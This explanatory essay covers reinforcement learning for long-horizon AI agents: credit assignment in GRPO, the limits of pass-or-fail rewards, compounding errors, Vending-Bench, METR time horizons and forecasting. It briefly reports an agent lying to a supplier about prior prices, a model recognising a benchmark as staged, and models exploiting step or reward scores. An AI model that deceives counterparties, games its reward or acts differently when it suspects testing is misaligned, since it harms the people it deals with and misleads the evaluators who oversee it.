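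advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two safeguards stop the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If 3,000 of the 10,000 tokens in a successful attempt follow a false lead, training reinforces them as strongly as the tokens that solved the problem.

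This can still work, because false leads are more common in failed attempts, so training over many attempts discourages them on balance. But longer attempts contain more false leads to average out. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that a model answering a single question writes roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, while an agent's attempt can run to a million tokens and more than 100 turns. It estimates that with 100 turns and one pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker relative to the noise. Agents trained this way can fall into an "echo trap", where they repeat themselves because training doesn't distinguish useful actions from redundant ones.

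*Drowning in Routine* (2026) traces part of the noise to routine turns. If an agent always has to open the same file first, opening it can't explain why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Training still makes the tokens for that step more likely after every success and less likely after every failure.

### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a model can learn from one result. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, each result carries on average

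−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. That is a full bit at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.08 bits at 1%, because nearly every result is the failure one would have expected.

GRPO also needs rewards to vary within the group. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. At a success rate of 1%, this happens 92% of the time (0.99⁸). Even with 64 attempts per task, it would happen 53% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, eight attempts all end the same way less than 1% of the time, so the model learns most from tasks it can already solve about half the time.

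The philosopher Toby Ord compared these amounts with pretraining in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). These are his rough upper limits:

| Kind of training | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 16 |
| Pretraining, for most of its length | about 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with 10,000 tokens per attempt | 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning with a million tokens per attempt | 0.000001 |

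The last row is the relevant one for agents. Ord's figure of a million tokens is a guess at how much OpenAI's o3 wrote when attempting tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Longer tasks would lower the limit further.

The same arithmetic explains why developers start with pretraining. An untrained network that picks one of 100,000 possible tokens at random is right, on average, once in 100,000 tries. Learning only whether it was right would give it about 0.0002 bits per try, while learning the correct token would give it nearly 17.

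Ord suspects that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks developers choose to train on, but adds little elsewhere. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically in mind, so progress on one test usually came with progress on many others. He expects fewer of these unplanned gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games is some evidence against this, unless its training included many similar games.

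However, bits differ greatly in value, as Ord points out. Many of the bits in pretraining concern details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while the result of an attempt always bears on how to do the task. A few bits can also improve a model a lot if it has already learned the possible solutions. Choosing the best of 1,000 known strategies takes only about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This fits the finding that much reinforcement learning selects among solutions a model could already produce. Ord's limits therefore apply more to how slowly a model could learn something entirely new through reinforcement learning than to how much a trained model can improve.

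Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives more direct evidence that reinforcement learning is inefficient. It estimates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computing to produce the same gain as giving the model 100 times more computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on limited data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

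### Rewards for single steps and turns

Researchers have tried to give models more than one reward per attempt. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one network on these labels and another only on whether the final answers were right. For each test problem, each network then picked the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. The network trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other. The model that wrote the solutions did not learn from these ratings, so the experiment shows that step labels improve checking, but it does not show how much they would improve an agent's training.

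Developers often train a network to give a finished text a single score that predicts how much people will like it. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), divided that score among the text's tokens according to how much attention the scoring network had paid to each one, which required no additional labels. The language model learned faster and more steadily, with almost no added computing. But attention only roughly indicates how much each token contributed to the score, and the texts were short compared with an agent's attempt at a task.

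Labelling or scoring steps is also risky when the model can learn to exploit the scores. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried step rewards for its R1 model and abandoned them, partly for this reason.

Much of the recent work assigns credit to whole turns. GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares attempts that reach the same situation. Suppose two shopping agents arrive at the same product page. One clicks "buy" and succeeds, while the other goes back to the search results and fails. Comparing only what happened from that page onwards gives "buy" a positive advantage, whatever the agents did earlier. Feng and colleagues reported success rates more than 12 percentage points above GRPO's on simulated household tasks and more than 9 points above it on simulated online shopping. These gains are large, but the method needs situations to recur exactly, which happens often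 in a simulated shop but rarely in a long piece of writing.

Other methods estimate the value of a turn without needing repeated situations. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes methods that train a separate network to estimate progress, and others that use a language model to judge an attempt afterwards. The method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects a segment of the attempt and, if it estimates that the segment helped, gives extra credit only to that segment.

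Dividing credit among turns can create new distortions. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a version of GRPO that counts each attempt's reward once per turn when calculating the average. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another fails after eight, the average is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Each token in the successful attempt then gets an advantage of 2 and each token in the failed one gets −0.5, compared with 1 and −1 under ordinary GRPO.

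The problem is far from solved. *Self-Credit* and *ProAS*, both from October 2026, still start from the problem that GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit. Most improvements so far have been on tasks that a computer can simulate and score thousands of times.

### Small errors over many steps

Once training is over, the main question is how reliably an agent can act. As in the Tower of Hanoi, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability pᵗ, if errors are independent and never corrected. It has even odds of success when pᵗ = 0.5, which gives

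t = ln 0.5 / ln p

This is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and about 693 for p = 0.999, so raising accuracy by less than one percentage point makes the manageable task about ten times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests made of short questions can hide progress, because a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on them. Each doubling of the length of task an agent can complete requires roughly halving its error rate, which may take a lot of work even though the scores hardly move.

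The formula is too pessimistic for agents that can correct themselves. If an agent with 99% accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the agent can manage about 693 steps instead of 69. This kind of repair is possible when a program fails its tests, because the agent can rewrite it, but not when the agent has sent an email it shouldn't have.

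#### What happens when a model sees its own mistakes

Errors aren't always independent either. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list that pairs common words with numbers, such as "apple" with 40 and "chair" with −15. In each turn, it gets one of the words and adds that word's number to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of them at this task, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy would be about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

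To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically cause another. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models, including the larger ones, did worse as the researchers inserted more errors.

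A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most probable way will follow a record full of mistakes with more. The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that write a chain of thought before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their chains of thought did not refer to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may also have made these models aim at the right answer instead of a likely continuation. If so, training with rewards for final results, however inefficient, helped to fix a weakness that came from training to predict text.

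In a further test, the models had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six. GPT-5, using a chain of thought, added 2,176 numbers with a success rate of 80%, or roughly one error in 10,000 additions. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

These models are from 2025, and a running total is much simpler than real work, where an agent has to choose among many possible actions. But Sinha and colleagues found that past errors also led to more errors in simulated household tasks and online shopping. Their results suggest that long tasks can go wrong without a credit-assignment problem, since the models had the complete plan and nobody was training them.

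### A simulated year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2, developed by Andon Labs, is a much messier test. An agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

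Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances from September, shown here in round figures:

| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times Astra's result, though no one has achieved the estimated score.

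Distant feedback probably explains only a small part of the gap. The score comes at the end, but the agent sees what sells each day and soon learns whether a supplier has delivered. Andon Labs says that the best models stay equally active all year, with no sign of getting worse, and that they get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. The strongest agents therefore seem able to act coherently for the whole year, but they don't run the business especially well.

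The score can also depend on things unrelated to ability. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recognised the test, recalled details of the paper that described it, and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were staged. It also placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices.

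A single final number also doesn't show how an agent earned the money. Claude Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid its previous distributor, multiplied them by about 0.79, and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged these lower prices. In real trade, a business might lose its reputation over lies like this years after the score was final.

Andon Labs has since let agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google start real businesses. In a snapshot on its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, 15 of these businesses had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results are weak evidence of whether any of them could succeed.

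### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests models mainly on software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. (A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.) In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

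The uncertainty was already large by then. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take people instead of timing anyone.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) repeats a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He adds that models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement and has no answer that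 a program can check.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish much sooner. The model may also be unreliable on shorter tasks. If failures occurred at a constant rate, as in the formula above, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have come from these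 easier gains.

A long task does not always have late feedback. A programmer who spends 16 hours on a task may run the program hundreds of times and see within seconds whether it works, and an agent can do the same. METR's results show that agents can carry out longer and longer software tasks, but not that they could do as well at equally long tasks with no feedback until the end.

#### Benchmarks and everyday work

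Results from inside companies are less impressive. OpenAI's agents now complete, without help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training, but only 29% of the time when building environments for training and testing models.

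In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from such figures that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He says that tests a program can score tend to consist of clearly defined tasks, while real work is messier. The gap is large, because a system with a benchmark horizon of about a week should complete far more than half of all three-hour tasks.

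But the figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks got harder, progress would look slower than it was. OpenAI researchers also know the company's code well, so they may finish in three hours a task that would take an outsider a day. The evidence supports Naam's claim that benchmark horizons don't carry over directly to ordinary work, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from late or unclear feedback.

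### Results that take months

GRPO needs many attempts at the same task from the same starting point. A computer can restart a programming exercise or a simulated shop as often as necessary, but nobody can launch the same company eight times in the same market and compare the results. Even when attempts run in parallel, each round of learning takes as long as the task. A model that learns only from the outcomes of six-month projects can improve at most twice a year.

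Forecasting avoids both problems. A forecast usually doesn't affect the event, so one outcome can score any number of forecasts. Each outcome is also labeled with the forecasts it concerns, and late feedback does little harm when it is labeled this way. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model makes four separate forecasts of each event. Once the result is known, training reinforces the forecasts that did better than the average of the four.

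Researchers can train a model to forecast without waiting for outcomes by using questions that have already been resolved. They give the model only material published before a certain date and ask for a probability. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A model gets the best average score by reporting its actual estimate of the probability. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

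*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 10,000 real forecasting questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. A combination of seven trained models reached a Brier score of 0.190 on new questions, better than much larger models of the time. In simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket, it made a $52 profit, a 10% return. Although the profit was small and simulated, the result shows that a model can learn something useful from outcomes that nobody could check when the questions were asked.

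*Do Your Own Research* (2026) also trained the model to gather its own evidence, with filters to block anything published too late. After training on questions from a set of just over 2,100, the model's probabilities matched the actual frequencies 30–40% better, and it made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. So rewarding the final forecast changed how the model did its research. The paper reports that the model beat Claude Opus 4.5, but the scores were 0.254 and 0.256 on 265 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

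Most of these questions concern the near future. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), the questions the researchers generated themselves had to resolve within three to seven days of the forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training on 52,183 questions made from news articles, with evidence dated more than 30 days before the answer.

Longer forecasts bring the delay back. A model's training data cover most events before the cutoff date, so a fair question has to be resolved after that date. Researchers may not know when the cutoff is. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the Qwen3 models gave inconsistent answers when asked for their cutoff dates. To train a model on five-year forecasts, researchers could use evidence from five years before the outcome, but a recent model's training data would already cover most of those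 years. They would have to use a model trained only on older text or wait for new outcomes.

A good forecaster could in principle provide early feedback on slow projects by predicting how they will turn out. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two research ideas will work better. With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to exploit the reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so the researchers added an earlier stage of training on examples of proper reasoning. An agent that learned from such predictions could exploit them too, by proposing ideas that are predicted to work well but don't.

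Past outcomes are more useful for predicting events than for judging the effects of decisions. Records may show that companies that cut their prices did badly the next year, but they can't show whether the price cuts were the cause. Someone training an agent to set prices therefore needs experiments or sound assumptions about causes, as well as many past results.
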